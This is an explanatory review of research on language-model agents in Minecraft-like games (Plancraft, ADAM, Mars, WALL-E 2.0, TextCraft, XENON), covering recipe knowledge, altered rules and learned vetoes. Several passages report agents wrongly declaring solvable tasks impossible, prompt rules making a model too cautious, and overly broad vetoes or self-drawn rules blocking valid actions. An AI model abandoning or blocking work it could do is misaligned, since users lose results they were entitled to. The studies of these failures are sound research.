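Every model that used "impossible" completed fewer solvable tasks once it had the option. The loss was 10 points for Llama 8B and Qwen3 and 2 to 4 points for the others.

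The models abandoned a much larger share of the solvable tasks. Dagan and colleagues don't specify which tasks their average number of "impossible" actions per task covers. It almost certainly covers only the solvable ones, because Llama 70B could not have reached an F1 of 0.71 with so few declarations across all 117 tasks. On that reading, five of the six models abandoned more than half of the solvable tasks. Llama 8B's F1 of 0.32 is barely above the 0.29 it would have got by declaring every task impossible.

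GPT-4o mini wrongly gave up on 60% of the solvable tasks as impossible, but its score fell by only 3 points, so it would have failed most of them anyway. Giving up cut its average use from 55,400 tokens per task to 32,600.

Whether the option helps therefore depends on the scoring. If a correct declaration counts as a success, GPT-4o mini's score over all 117 tasks rises from about 19% to about 33% (calculated from its F1 and the figures in the table). If only crafted items count, its score falls. Spending hours on an impossible task may be worse than sometimes quitting too soon, but users may disagree when the agent gives up on an item it could have crafted.

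Looking up recipes helped some models judge which tasks were possible. Llama 70B declared 43% of solvable tasks impossible without search and 8% with it, and its F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.71. Worked examples also helped. When the researchers removed the two examples from the prompt, Llama 70B abandoned 17% of solvable tasks and its success rate fell from 65% to 53%.

In another attempt at the glazed terracotta, Llama 8B found the correct recipe but still wrongly declared the task impossible. Its stated reason was that the inventory contained no light gray terracotta, "only a single light_gray_terracotta", which was in the wrong slot for smelting. The model had everything it needed, because the slot didn't matter.

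Another option is to let only one agent declare a target impossible. In the Plancraft team in *Agents that Matter* (2026), that agent is the validator, though every agent can search for recipes.

### Ghost in the Minecraft

In earlier work on the full game, *Ghost in the Minecraft*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave an agent a knowledge base made from the Minecraft Wiki and the game's crafting and smelting recipes. For each goal, software retrieves the most relevant text, and a language model picks out the materials and tools required. Each of these becomes a new goal, and the process repeats until nothing more is required. The agent then starts with the raw materials and works up to the original goal.

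Unlike the recipes in DECKARD's graph, these came from the game, so the model only had to read them correctly.

The agent's success rate at obtaining a diamond was 47.5 percentage points higher than the previous best of around 20%. It also obtained all 262 items in the technology tree of the Overworld, Minecraft's main world, while earlier agents had obtained 78. Recipes alone don't explain these gains, since many earlier agents had learned to control the keyboard and mouse directly, while this one chose from ready-made actions such as "mine" and "craft".

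Zhu and colleagues still considered feedback essential, because an agent that doesn't know the outcome of its actions may repeat a failed plan. After each action, their software reports whether it succeeded and describes the inventory and surroundings. The model has to explain any failure before it writes a new plan.

### What a recipe cannot fix

Supplying recipes prevents errors that feedback could correct only after a failed attempt. This is a large advantage in Plancraft, which gives no error message when a recipe is wrong. But supplying recipes requires a complete reference for the version of the game in use, such as the lookup in *EviCraft*. Without one, an agent has to learn the rules from its failures, as in the survival game Mars.

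Models still fail many tasks even when they can search a perfect reference. With search, Llama 70B completed 91% of Plancraft's easy tasks but only 31% of the hard ones, which need longer chains of recipes. Llama 8B completed only 22% of the tasks with shaped recipes, although the search results included the correct position for each ingredient.

TextCraft's prompt lists the recipes, so the agent has to use them but does not have to recall them. In an example from *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), the goal is to craft an andesite wall, and only three of the 13 listed recipes are needed. Six andesite make the wall, one diorite and one cobblestone make two andesite, and two quartz and two cobblestone make two diorite. The agent therefore has to craft andesite three times and diorite twice, which takes 4 quartz and 7 cobblestone. When a command fails, the game returns "Could not execute", so the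 agent at least gets a signal that something went wrong.

In *BiPACE*, Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, succeeded at only 6.8% of TextCraft tasks, even though its prompt included the recipes and an instruction not to invent new ones. With reinforcement learning, in which the model practised the game and received a reward for success, its best score during training was 91.1%. The model had the recipes both times, so it had learned to use them, and perhaps also to write commands in the right format.

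Correct plans can also fail in the controller. *StructAgent* (2026) describes a Minecraft agent that, when making iron and more advanced items, most often failed at the last crafting step. It had completed every earlier step, but its mouse clicks missed the squares of the crafting grid, and it sometimes retried more than 100 times. In other runs it walked away from its crafting table and could no longer reach it. The code had a function for picking the table up again, but the check that would have reported a failure was disabled.

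### Scores from newer models

Later studies have tested newer models on Plancraft, though not the strongest ones of late 2026. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Working alone, the models averaged 56.8% on 100 tasks. Each agent had at most 10 turns, so the result isn't comparable with Llama 70B's 67%.

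Teams of agents did worse, averaging between 17% and 35% depending on how the researchers organized them. Kim and colleagues describe teams in which one agent looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and only the third agent did any crafting. The teams had the same total budget as a single agent, so dividing the work this way left less of it for the task.

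*Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* used GPT-4.1 mini, a 2025 model, on the same 117 tasks as Dagan and colleagues. A simple agent that alternated reasoning and action scored 41.0%, and an agent that wrote its own code scored 49.6%. Both figures count correct declarations of impossibility as successes. The scores for each difficulty level imply that the simple agent got all 20 impossible tasks right but completed only 28 of the 97 solvable ones, and none of the hard ones. It averaged 7.3 steps per task out of a possible 30, so it probably declared most of its failed tasks impossible. The code-writing agent completed 39 solvable tasks and recognised 19 of the impossible ones.

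## ADAM: Minecraft with altered recipes

Changing a game's recipes helps to show whether an agent remembers them or works them out, because some of what the model remembers is then wrong. Yu and Lu (2024), in *Adam*, tried this with Minecraft. They removed some of the dependencies in the technology tree, added others, and ran the same agents in both versions of the game. One of the agents was Voyager. Another was their own agent, ADAM, which learns recipes by experiment. (Lee and colleagues later used ADAM as a baseline for XENON.)

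### The same agents in both games

All the agents used a January 2024 version of GPT-4-turbo, and each had three runs of up to 200 steps. The table gives the average number of steps to the first item of each kind, with the number of successful runs in brackets. Figures before the arrows are for the normal recipes, and those after are for the altered recipes. "Voyager, guided" is Voyager with the test's targets, such as a diamond, added to its tasks.

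| Agent | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 51 (2) → 91 (2) | 96 (1) → 139 (1) | none → none | none → none |
| Reflexion | 60 (3) → 76 (2) | 122 (2) → 120 (2) | none → none | none → none |
| AutoGPT | 49 (2) → 82 (2) | 103 (2) → 124 (1) | none → none | none → none |
| Voyager | 8 (3) → 95 (2) | 10 (3) → 152 (2) | 27 (3) → none | 113 (2) → none |
| Voyager, guided | 7 (3) → 108 (2) | 11 (3) → 176 (1) | 24 (3) → none | 75 (2) → none |
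| ADAM | 23 (3) → 28 (3) | 33 (3) → 52 (3) | 53 (3) → 94 (3) | 68 (3) → 109 (2) |

With the normal recipes, Voyager made a wooden tool in 8 steps and an iron tool in every run. With the altered ones, it needed 95 steps for a wooden tool and 152 for a stone tool, and it never made an iron tool. No agent except ADAM got further than raw iron.

The averages seem to leave out failed runs, so they understate the damage. One of Voyager's three runs hadn't produced a wooden tool after 200 steps. Counting that run as 200 steps would raise the average from 95 to 130.

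Three runs per agent with each set of recipes is very few, but combining the two versions of Voyager gives a clearer result. They made an iron tool in all six runs with the normal recipes and in none of the six with the altered ones. If the recipes had made no difference, the chance of all six successes falling under the same set of recipes would be 2/924, or about 0.2%.

ADAM also slowed down, and one of its runs no longer reached a diamond. Since ADAM doesn't depend on remembered recipes in the same way, its slower progress suggests that the altered game was somewhat harder in itself, perhaps because some items needed more preparation. This added difficulty can't explain much of Voyager's decline. ADAM's steps to an iron tool rose by a factor of about 1.8, and the same increase would have taken Voyager from 27 steps to about 48, well within the limit.

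In the normal game, ADAM took about three times as many steps as Voyager to make a wooden tool, probably because it spent some of them on experiments. Yu and Lu report that ADAM reached diamonds 2.2 times as fast as the best alternative, but this figure is for a version that runs several experiments at once, which needed 34 steps against 75 for the guided Voyager. The ordinary ADAM needed 68 steps, a small difference from Voyager's 75 given only three runs each.

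### Finding a recipe by removing items

ADAM starts with a single action, gathering logs, and gains others as it obtains new items. The software replaces the name of each action with a letter, so GPT-4-turbo can't tell from the name what the action does. ADAM then investigates each new action as follows:

1. The software starts a fresh copy of the game and gives the character all the kinds of item that ADAM has seen so far. It performs the action and records which items disappeared and which appeared, then repeats the trial.
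2. GPT-4-turbo reads these records and guesses which items the action requires (the causes) and which it produces (the effects).
3. The software tries the action with only the guessed causes in the inventory. If the product never appears, the list must be missing something, and the model guesses again.
4. If the product does appear, the software repeats the action with one of the causes left out, and does this for each cause in turn. If the product still appears, the software strikes that item off the list. If it never appears, the item stays.

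The items that survive become arrows in ADAM's dependency graph.

Yu and Lu illustrate the method with planks. In the records, logs disappear and planks appear, and the model infers that the action needs logs and a crafting table. The software first removes the logs. No planks appear, so it keeps the arrow from logs to planks. It then puts the logs back and removes the crafting table. Planks still appear, so it deletes the arrow from the table. This is correct, because a player can make planks in the small grid on the inventory screen.

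The mistake about the table probably came from the prompt, not from what the model remembered about planks. The prompt contains a worked example about a redstone torch, with a sentence stating that the crafting task "also requires crafting_table". The model's explanation for planks repeats that sentence almost word for word. (The example is also wrong, since a redstone torch fits in Minecraft's small grid too.) The removal test doesn't depend on the source of a false belief, so it would work equally well on a recipe from an outdated guide.

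The model's guess still saves time, because without it the software would have to test every item ADAM had seen. Step 4 can only shorten the list, so if the model misses a cause, another guess has to supply it.

The test can also go wrong when an action sometimes fails by chance, as when the character can't find any ore. Suppose an item isn't needed, and the action succeeds without it with probability p on each try. After k tries, the chance that the software wrongly keeps the item is

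P(wrongly kept) = (1 − p)ᵏ.

The code that YuShu released in *Initial commit* makes two tries by default. If the action works 70% of the time, the software wrongly keeps an unnecessary item 9% of the time. More tries would reduce this error rate but use more steps.

Items that can replace each other pose a different problem. Either a wooden or a stone pickaxe will mine stone, so if the model listed both, testing the removal of each while the other was available would make both look unnecessary. YuShu's code avoids this by permanently leaving out an item once the product has appeared without it, so the test then shows that the second pickaxe is needed.

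The finished graph shows which items an action requires but not how many. Wrong quantities were a common error in Codex's recipes for DECKARD, but quantities matter less in ADAM because its ready-made actions work in bulk. One call gathers 12 logs, for example, and another mines 16 blocks of stone.

Yu and Lu measured accuracy by counting how many arrows someone would have to add, delete or reverse to correct a learned graph. ADAM's graph needed about 2 changes, while a graph with no arrows would have needed 32. The removal tests account for only part of this accuracy. ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT had no such tests, but their graphs needed only 4 or 5 changes when they, like ADAM, studied one action at a time and ruled out causes that came after their effects. Without those two techniques, ADAM's graph needed 19 changes. The removal tests also made ADAM's learning faster, up to 4.4 times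 as fast for actions that collect materials.

### Voyager may have received false error messages

Voyager normally learns that a recipe is false from its crafting function's messages about missing ingredients. Yu and Lu kept these messages in all their Voyager experiments, including those with altered recipes. But they note in *ADAM* (2025), the conference version of their paper, that the messages "may not align with the changes".

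The crafting function identifies missing items by comparing the inventory with a table of recipes. If the table still held the old recipes, the function's messages about missing items did not match the altered game.

Suppose the altered recipe for a wooden pickaxe used planks and a log instead of planks and sticks. An accurate message would list a log as missing, and Voyager could correct its program on the next attempt. A message based on the old table would list two sticks, confirming GPT-4-turbo's false memory of the recipe when feedback would normally correct it. Once the character had the sticks, the function would report no missing ingredients, but the character still couldn't craft the pickaxe.

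Voyager's collapse has two possible causes, and the experiment can't separate them. The model may have kept using recipes it had learned in training despite signs that they had changed, or it may have followed false instructions from the software. Running Voyager in the altered game with accurate messages would show how much each contributed. A run with messages that report only the failure would also help, because it would remove the false instructions.

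ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT played through ADAM's software and didn't get Voyager's messages. The altered recipes delayed their first wooden tool by 16 to 40 steps on average, compared with 87 for Voyager and 101 for the guided version. We would expect this difference if false messages caused some of Voyager's delay. But the three agents also used ADAM's ready-made actions, so they had less need to remember recipes.

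### What else ADAM had in its favour

ADAM chooses from 41 actions that the researchers wrote in advance, plus six basic movements, while Voyager writes its own programs. None of ADAM's actions crafts an acacia axe, so it can't attempt one. The experiment therefore tests how agents handle false recipes but reveals little about invented items.

The ready-made actions also contain some knowledge of the game. In YuShu's code, the action for mining iron first checks that the character has a stone pickaxe. The action for a crafting table checks for four planks, discards them and gives the character a table with a cheat command instead of using the game's crafting system. The researchers also decided which items unlock which actions, so ADAM doesn't waste its first steps trying to mine diamonds.

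Hiding the names of the actions makes ADAM's task harder, because the model has to discover what each letter does. But it also makes the model less likely to be misled by recipes it remembers, since an action called "B" doesn't suggest a recipe. The item names remain visible, however, and the prompt explains that crafting combines materials and that smelting needs fuel and a furnace, so GPT-4-turbo could still use some of its prior knowledge of Minecraft.

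ADAM's largest advantage may be that it doesn't have to gather materials for its experiments. The software supplies every item ADAM has seen before, so a failed trial uses up a step but no wood or iron. Voyager has to collect whatever its programs use. ADAM starts with an empty inventory only for the final task, after it has learned the recipes.

### Remembering recipes and inferring them

Yu and Lu also tested how well different models could do ADAM's guessing step. To find out which recipes the models already knew, they wrote MC-QA, a quiz of 754 questions on the recipes in Minecraft 1.19. Each question follows three solved examples and asks for the ingredients of one item, in any order and without quantities.

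Some questions are easier than they look. The one question printed in the paper asks for the ingredients of an acacia chest boat, and an example above it shows that a birch chest boat takes a birch boat and a chest. A model could answer by changing the type of wood, much as Codex may have done with the materials in its tool recipes.

OpenAI's GPT models did much better on the quiz than the open-weight models, including Meta's Llama 2. The researchers then fine-tuned some of the Llama models on MC-QA, which gave them more knowledge of the normal recipes. The next table shows how many of 35 actions ADAM learned correctly with each model after the removal tests, and the average number of unnecessary or wrong items in the model's guesses before those tests.

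| Model | Actions learned, normal | Actions learned, altered | Wrong items per guess, normal | Wrong items per guess, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 35 | 35 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 35 | 35 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 34 | 32 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 23 | 16 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Llama 2 70B, tuned on recipes | 27 | 15 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Llama 2 13B, tuned on recipes | 5 | 0 | 1.8 | no figure |

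The difference between recall and inference is clearest in the two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. In the normal game, where the recipes were true, ADAM learned 27 actions with the model tuned on them and 23 with the untuned one. In the altered game it learned 15 with the tuned model and 16 with the untuned one. The extra knowledge no longer helped, though it doesn't seem to have done much harm, since a difference of one action is too small to mean anything. Knowing the recipes isn't enough even when they are true. With the 13-billion-parameter model, which was tuned on the same quiz, ADAM learned only 5 of the 35 actions in the normal game.

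GPT-4-turbo knew the normal recipes well, but inside ADAM it still learned all 35 actions in both the normal and altered games. Inside Voyager, the same model never made an iron tool in the altered game. Its knowledge of the normal recipes evidently didn't prevent it from learning new ones when it had good evidence of them.

The evidence in ADAM's prompt is unusually good, though, because the records list which items disappeared and which appeared during an action. The model can read the ingredients of an altered recipe almost directly, and has to infer only what an action needs but doesn't use up, such as a furnace or a pickaxe. Much of the technology tree also stayed the same, so Yu and Lu overstate the change when they say the GPT models have no prior knowledge of the altered game. ADAM investigates every action as if it were unknown, so GPT-4-turbo never faced Voyager's problem of having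 to notice, halfway through a task, that a recipe it relied on had stopped working.

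## Mars: a survival game whose rules defy common sense

ADAM learned its altered Minecraft recipes in separate trials, with software supplying the items. *Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives agents a harder job. Its game can change the landscape and the animals as well as the recipes, and the agent has to work out the new rules while it looks for food and water.

### From Crafter to Mars

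Mars is a modified version of Crafter, a small two-dimensional survival game that resembles Minecraft. The world is a grid of 64 by 64 squares, and the player sees an area of 7 by 9. The goal is to unlock 22 achievements, such as collecting coal, placing a table and killing a zombie, without dying. The player has 17 fixed actions. One of them, "do", mines, attacks or drinks, depending on what the character faces.

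As with ADAM, the fixed list rules out invented items like the acacia axe, so an agent can only be wrong about what an action requires or produces.

Tang and colleagues change three parts of the game. Terrain changes move materials to unusual places and alter what happens when the player walks on them, so lava may be safe to cross. Survival changes affect creatures, food and drink. A cow may shoot arrows, for example, and a zombie may be good to eat. Changes to task dependencies affect what each block yields, which tool the player needs to mine it, and what materials tables and furnaces require. The ingredients of tools stay the same.

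In one test world, only the dependencies differ from Crafter's. Grass gives wood, and stone blocks, which the player can mine by hand, give diamonds. Building a table takes two diamonds. With a table and a wooden pickaxe, the player can get iron from coal blocks and coal from diamond blocks, which is enough to make an iron pickaxe. The player can get stone only by cutting trees, which requires an iron pickaxe. So the player has to make the stone pickaxe, an early tool in the normal game, after the iron one.

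Every achievement is still possible. Software searches each new world for deadlocks, such as needing a wooden pickaxe to collect the wood for a wooden pickaxe. It also checks that the player can reach every material and that there is enough of each. No world contains new items, and anything that lowers a resource such as health has a counterpart that raises it. Each of the 22 achievements is worth one point, and changes in health count for a tenth of a point each. Skilled Crafter players earned rewards of 16 to 18 in the seven test worlds after five episodes.

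### GPT-4 in the altered worlds

All the language-model agents used a January 2024 version of GPT-4, which received a text description of the screen. The first two were ReAct and Reflexion, the general-purpose designs from the Voyager and ADAM comparisons. The third, a simplified version of Voyager, split each task into subgoals and kept successful plans in a skill library. The fourth, which Tang and colleagues call induction from reflection, added a step for writing down rules.

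GPT-4 was fairly accurate about the normal game, Crafter, answering 81% of 72 multiple-choice questions correctly. Its prompts also included a warning that some mechanics differed from Minecraft's.

The main measure is Crafter's usual score:

S = exp((1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)) − 1

Here sᵢ is the percentage of trials in which the agent unlocks achievement i. The logarithm gives rare achievements more weight and keeps scores low. An agent that unlocked the same 11 of the 22 achievements in every trial, and no others, would score only 9%. The table gives scores in percent over nine trials.

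| World | ReAct | Reflexion | Skill library | Induction from reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal Crafter | 8.0 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 13.0 |
| Terrain | 7.6 | 7.4 | 11.9 | 11.8 |
| Survival | 8.0 | 5.5 | 9.7 | 11.0 |
| Dependencies | 4.6 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 6.9 |
| Terrain and survival | 7.1 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Terrain and dependencies | 3.8 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| Survival and dependencies | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
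| All three | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Changing only the terrain or only the survival rules did little harm. Changing the dependencies cut the skill-library agent's score from 8.3% to 1.5% and ReAct's from 8.0% to 4.6%. With all three changes, no language-model agent scored above 1%.

The GPT-4 agents could have done worse in the altered worlds because their beliefs were wrong there or because those worlds are harder to play. DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning agent that starts with no beliefs about Minecraft, helps to separate the two explanations. After a million steps of training in each world, it scored 14.2% in normal Crafter, 12.1% with changed dependencies and 4.0% with all three changes. The world with all three changes is evidently difficult for any agent. But changing the dependencies alone lowered DreamerV3's score only slightly, so most of the GPT-4 agents' decline in the world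 with changed dependencies probably came from their beliefs.

Tang and colleagues also added the rules of normal Crafter to ReAct's prompt. This barely changed the agent's reward in the normal game, but cut it from 5.0 to 1.8 in the version with changed dependencies. Reminding GPT-4 of the usual rules seems to have made it harder to notice that they no longer applied.

### A memory that stores only successes

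With changed dependencies, the skill-library agent did worse than ReAct because its memory recorded wrong explanations for its successes. One part of the agent writes a plan and another chooses the actions, which can differ from the plan. Suppose the plan for collecting wood is to mine a tree, but the agent accidentally mines some grass on the way and obtains wood. Because the task succeeded, the software stores the plan, which still lists mining a tree as the way to collect wood.

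Tang and colleagues found two plans of this kind in the library. In that world a tree gives no wood, and an agent can't cut it without an iron pickaxe. But the library returns the plan whenever the agent needs wood, marked as a success. The library doesn't keep failed plans, which would have been useful evidence.

Voyager's library was less exposed to this particular mistake, since it stored the program that had actually run.

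### Discovering a rule and using it

An agent can fail in Mars because it hasn't discovered a rule or because it doesn't act on a rule it knows. To separate these problems, Tang and colleagues gave ReAct the true rules of the world where survival settings and dependencies were changed. Its score rose from 1.3% to 9.2%. In normal Crafter, ReAct scored 11.6% when its prompt included that game's rules.

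So most of the loss came from not knowing the rules. ReAct lost 6.7 points in the altered world without the rules and 2.4 points with them. Measured by reward, having the rules recovered only about half of the loss. These results come from a single world, though, and some of the remaining difference could come from the world itself.

The printed transcripts contain both kinds of failure. In one, the character is badly dehydrated and standing in front of water, but drinking has no effect because it requires a sapling in this world. Mars gives no error message. GPT-4 correctly observes that trying again probably won't help, but doesn't consider that drinking might require an item.

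In another, GPT-4 works out that a table requires two diamonds, then plans to mine grass for more wood and place the table. It applies one new rule, that grass gives wood, but ignores the new diamond requirement it has just stated.

More recent models also have trouble inferring hidden rules. In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) gave models such as GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash records of past adventures with enough evidence to identify the rule, such as which weapon defeats which guardian, then had them carry out a new quest. People outperformed the best model by 13% on completing quests efficiently and by 30% on stating the rule. Replacing meaningful names with invented ones made little difference, so prior knowledge can't be the whole problem. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

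### Induction from reflection

Tang and colleagues' own agent adds a rule library to the skill library. After each attempt at a subgoal, whether the agent succeeded, failed or ran out of time, GPT-4 reads the record of what happened and writes a possible rule of the game. Later prompts for choosing tasks, planning and acting include these rules.

When dependencies were changed, the agent that wrote down rules scored 6.9%, compared with 1.5% for the skill-library agent. Writing down rules also helped in normal Crafter, where the rules are ordinary, raising the score from 8.3% to 13.0%. In the world with all three changes, the rule-writing agent scored only 0.6%.

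After five episodes, the library contained at most about 28% of the true rules, and at best 68% of its rules were correct. These figures are approximate because GPT-4 made the comparisons. Rules about terrain were the easiest to find, and rules about dependencies were the hardest.

Tang and colleagues trace many of the gaps to GPT-4's prior knowledge. In one world, mining a diamond block by hand gives coal. The agent rarely finds this out, because GPT-4 treats an iron pickaxe as necessary and doesn't try without one. Even when the agent mined a diamond block by accident and the prompt showed that it had received coal, GPT-4 wrote the rule that interacting with a diamond block "collects the diamond".

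The prompt may have contributed, because one of its worked examples includes the conclusion that stone "cannot be mined by hand", which is true in normal Crafter but false in at least three of the altered worlds. Tang and colleagues didn't test whether the example affected the rules.

### WALL-E 2.0: rules that reject an action

A rule written in English can be ignored, as the plan for the table shows. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *WALL-E 2.0*, turned learned rules into code that checks each action before the agent carries it out. Their agent, also based on GPT-4, learns in four stages:

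1. GPT-4 predicts whether each proposed action will succeed. The software compares the predictions with what happens and collects the wrong ones.
2. GPT-4 reads recent actions and their results and writes rules about when an action fails. It also builds a graph of which items require or use up others, while a separate map records where the agent has seen things.
3. GPT-4 translates this knowledge into short Python functions. Given the current state and a proposed action, a function returns a verdict, a reason and a suggestion.
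4. The software deletes rules that have made a wrong judgment, then selects the most useful of the rest.

The selection in the last stage is a maximum coverage problem. If C(r) is the set of GPT-4's wrong predictions that rule r corrects, the software looks for the set of rules R that solves

maximise |⋃ C(r)| over all r in R, with |R| ≤ l,

where l is the largest number of rules allowed. It approximates the answer by repeatedly adding the rule that corrects the most remaining errors. Suppose rule A corrects errors 1 to 5, B corrects 4 to 6 and C corrects 2 and 3. The software picks A, then B for the sake of error 6, and drops C.

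One of the rules learned in Mars is that making a tool fails if there is no table nearby. Suppose the agent has wood and proposes to make a wooden pickaxe, but its table is several screens away. Because the action is "make", the function checks the list of nearby objects for a table. It doesn't find one, so it rejects the action, gives the missing table as the reason and suggests moving closer to one. GPT-4 then proposes walking to the table, and the same command passes the check once the agent arrives. The rejected action never reaches the game, and the agent gets an explanation that Mars would not have given.

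The next table compares this agent with induction from reflection, again over nine trials.

| World | Score, reflection | Score, WALL-E 2.0 | Reward, reflection | Reward, WALL-E 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal Crafter | 13.0 | 20.3 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Terrain | 11.8 | 27.8 | 8.0 | 10.7 |
| Survival | 11.0 | 50.8 | 7.7 | 13.8 |
| Dependencies | 6.9 | 9.3 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Terrain and survival | 6.7 | 8.6 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
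| Terrain and dependencies | 7.1 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| Survival and dependencies | 2.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| All three | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

Much of WALL-E 2.0's improvement comes from the survival world, where cows shoot arrows and zombies and skeletons don't attack. Zhou and colleagues report that results there depended heavily on how many cows started near the agent. Over the seven altered worlds, WALL-E 2.0's average score is about 15%, against 7% for induction from reflection. Without the survival world, the averages are about 9% and 6%.

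The gains are small wherever the dependencies change. A likely reason is that the rules predict only whether an action will fail, while many actions in these worlds succeed but produce something unexpected. For example, mining a diamond block works but yields coal. Rejecting actions doesn't show the agent where to find diamonds. The graph and the suggestions can include that information, but the agent may not follow them.

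Further tests, averaged over the altered worlds, show which parts of the method matter. Having GPT-4 predict outcomes without learned rules raised the score only from 4.0% to 4.1%, so asking the model to check itself barely helped. Putting the learned rules in the agent's prompt raised the score to 7.4%, and using them to check actions raised it to 15.3%. But when the software skipped the selection stage and kept every rule, the score fell to 1.6%, so letting bad rules veto actions was worse than having no rules.

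### The same idea in TextCraft

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined vetoes with a memory of successes in *Aligning Progress and Feasibility*. Their agent, which uses the 2024 model GPT-4o, has two memories. One stores past successes as stages, such as gathering string, making wool and crafting a banner, and supplies a plan for the current task. The other stores Python rules learned from rejected actions.

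In TextCraft, the text game whose prompt lists the recipes, a simple agent first played 50 practice tasks. The game accepted 497 of its actions and rejected 219. GPT-4o wrote seven rules to explain the rejections, and the software kept three. These check that the quantity in a crafting command matches a listed recipe and that the agent has enough of each ingredient. For example, a red banner takes six red wool and a stick, so the rules would stop an agent from trying to make one with five wool. They should also stop recipes the model invents, which wouldn't match anything on the list.

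The agent completed 94% of 100 new tasks. ReAct completed 62%, WALL-E 2.0 66%, and the best of the other methods 88%. This comparison may understate how well WALL-E 2.0 can perform. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, Wen and colleagues measured 83% for it, while Zhou and colleagues had reported 98% with a different model and setup.

Wen and colleagues didn't test the TextCraft agent without its rules, so we can't tell how much of the 94% comes from the vetoes. They did run that comparison in ALFWorld, where removing the rules raised the share of invalid actions from 12% to 26% and lowered success from 95% to 86%.

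They also compared ways of applying the rules on 50 of the household tasks. The agent completed 88% with no rules and 94% with the rules as code. With the rules written in the prompt, it made far fewer invalid actions but completed 84%, and Wen and colleagues suggest that these rules made the model too cautious. The differences amount to only a few tasks, but the advantage of code agrees with what Zhou and colleagues found in Mars.

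### When a rule blocks too much

A veto is dangerous when the rule behind it is too broad, because it can prevent the agent from discovering that the rule is wrong. One rule that Zhou and colleagues print requires a wooden pickaxe or better for mining stone, which is correct in normal Crafter. In the world where only the dependencies change, the player has to mine stone by hand to get the diamonds for a table, so the same rule would keep the agent from making any tool in the game. The software would delete the rule after one success at mining stone by hand, but the rule blocks the attempt.

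Agents can also hold themselves back by drawing too broad a lesson. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), one agent concluded from a failed fusion that it should "never combine tier-3 gems".

Both veto systems have a partial safeguard against false rules. Wen and colleagues' agent can revise a rejected action up to five times, after which the software carries out the last proposal. Zhou and colleagues' pseudocode also lets the last proposal through when it reaches a limit. A model that keeps proposing the rejected action can therefore disprove a false rule, but a model that follows the rule's suggestion will never test it.

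Agents can also learn false rules when outcomes are random. Gathering materials at night in Mars often fails because of hostile creatures, but sometimes works. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't represent this randomness and usually treats such actions as failures. *One Life to Learn* (2025) addresses random environments. It tests learned models of a Crafter variant on matching cases, such as mining stone with and without the required pickaxe, so a model that always predicts failure does badly.

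The model can also make mistakes when it turns a correct rule into code. WALL-E 2.0 learned that placing an object fails without the required materials, but the function printed in the paper checks whether the object itself is in the inventory. A Crafter player never carries a table, so the function, taken literally, would reject every attempt to place one. Although the function is meant to prevent impossible actions, it would then suggest collecting or crafting a table first, which the game doesn't allow. Another function accepts a diamond pickaxe as a tool for mining iron. Crafter has no such item, but this error is harmless because the agent can never have one.

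A third function queries the language model for the materials a tool requires, instead of storing the recipe itself, and compares the result with the inventory. If the model returned Minecraft's recipe for a wooden pickaxe, the function would require sticks, which don't exist in Crafter.

Wen and colleagues protect against false vetoes by discarding any rule that would have blocked even one successful action in the practice data. How well this works depends on what the agent tried. If a rule wrongly blocks a fraction q of good actions, and the practice data contain n independent good actions, the chance that the rule survives is

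P(rule survives) = (1 − q)ⁿ.

A rule survives checking against TextCraft's 497 accepted actions if it blocks none of them. The chance of this is 0.7% for a rule that wrongly blocks 1% of good actions, and 61% for one that blocks 0.1%. In a world like Mars, the rare cases may matter most, because an agent guided by common sense seldom tries to mine stone with its hands.

Other researchers reduce the influence of any single rule. In *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (2026), each rule gives possible outcomes a score between −1 and 1, and the software combines the scores of many rules. One rule for Plancraft mildly rewards any change in the output slot, which is sometimes wrong. Other rules can outweigh it, but they can also outweigh a correct rule.

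*MetaAct* (2026) keeps the veto but doesn't let the model write code. Instead, the model fills in a form with a limited set of conditions, and a fixed program turns the form into a check. This should prevent translation errors like the one about tables, but the agent can't learn a rule that the form can't express. The software tests each check by replaying the agent's past experience, which can expose a false rule only if the agent has already done what the rule forbids.

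## XENON: correcting the stored recipe when the model will not

WALL-E 2.0 and MetaAct both use a language model to generate their rules. In XENON, built in response to DECKARD's uncorrected recipes, the model makes a first guess at every recipe, but ordinary software rewrites the guesses that keep failing. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) first described the agent in *Don't Just Follow MLLM Plans*, under the name REPOA. Lee and colleagues presented the revised version in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

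After each step, XENON receives only binary feedback, success or failure, so an invented item and a shortage of planks would produce the same report. Lee and colleagues also had the model try to correct itself from this feedback, so their study is the closest test of whether telling a model that a step failed is enough to correct the belief behind the failure.

### A model that repeats its answer

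The model is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the goals are 67 Minecraft items, from sticks to diamond armor. XENON starts every episode with an empty inventory. Before the model predicts any recipes, XENON carries out three plans written by people, for an iron sword, a golden sword and a diamond, and records the recipes they involve. The model then predicts the remaining recipes. Whenever a predicted recipe includes an ingredient that isn't in the graph yet, the software adds the ingredient and prompts the model for its recipe too.

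The graph grew to 75 items this way, and about six of them did not exist. Of the predicted recipes, 57% included something unnecessary, and the same share left out something required. The software can't simply delete unfamiliar names, because they might belong to real items outside the 67 goals.

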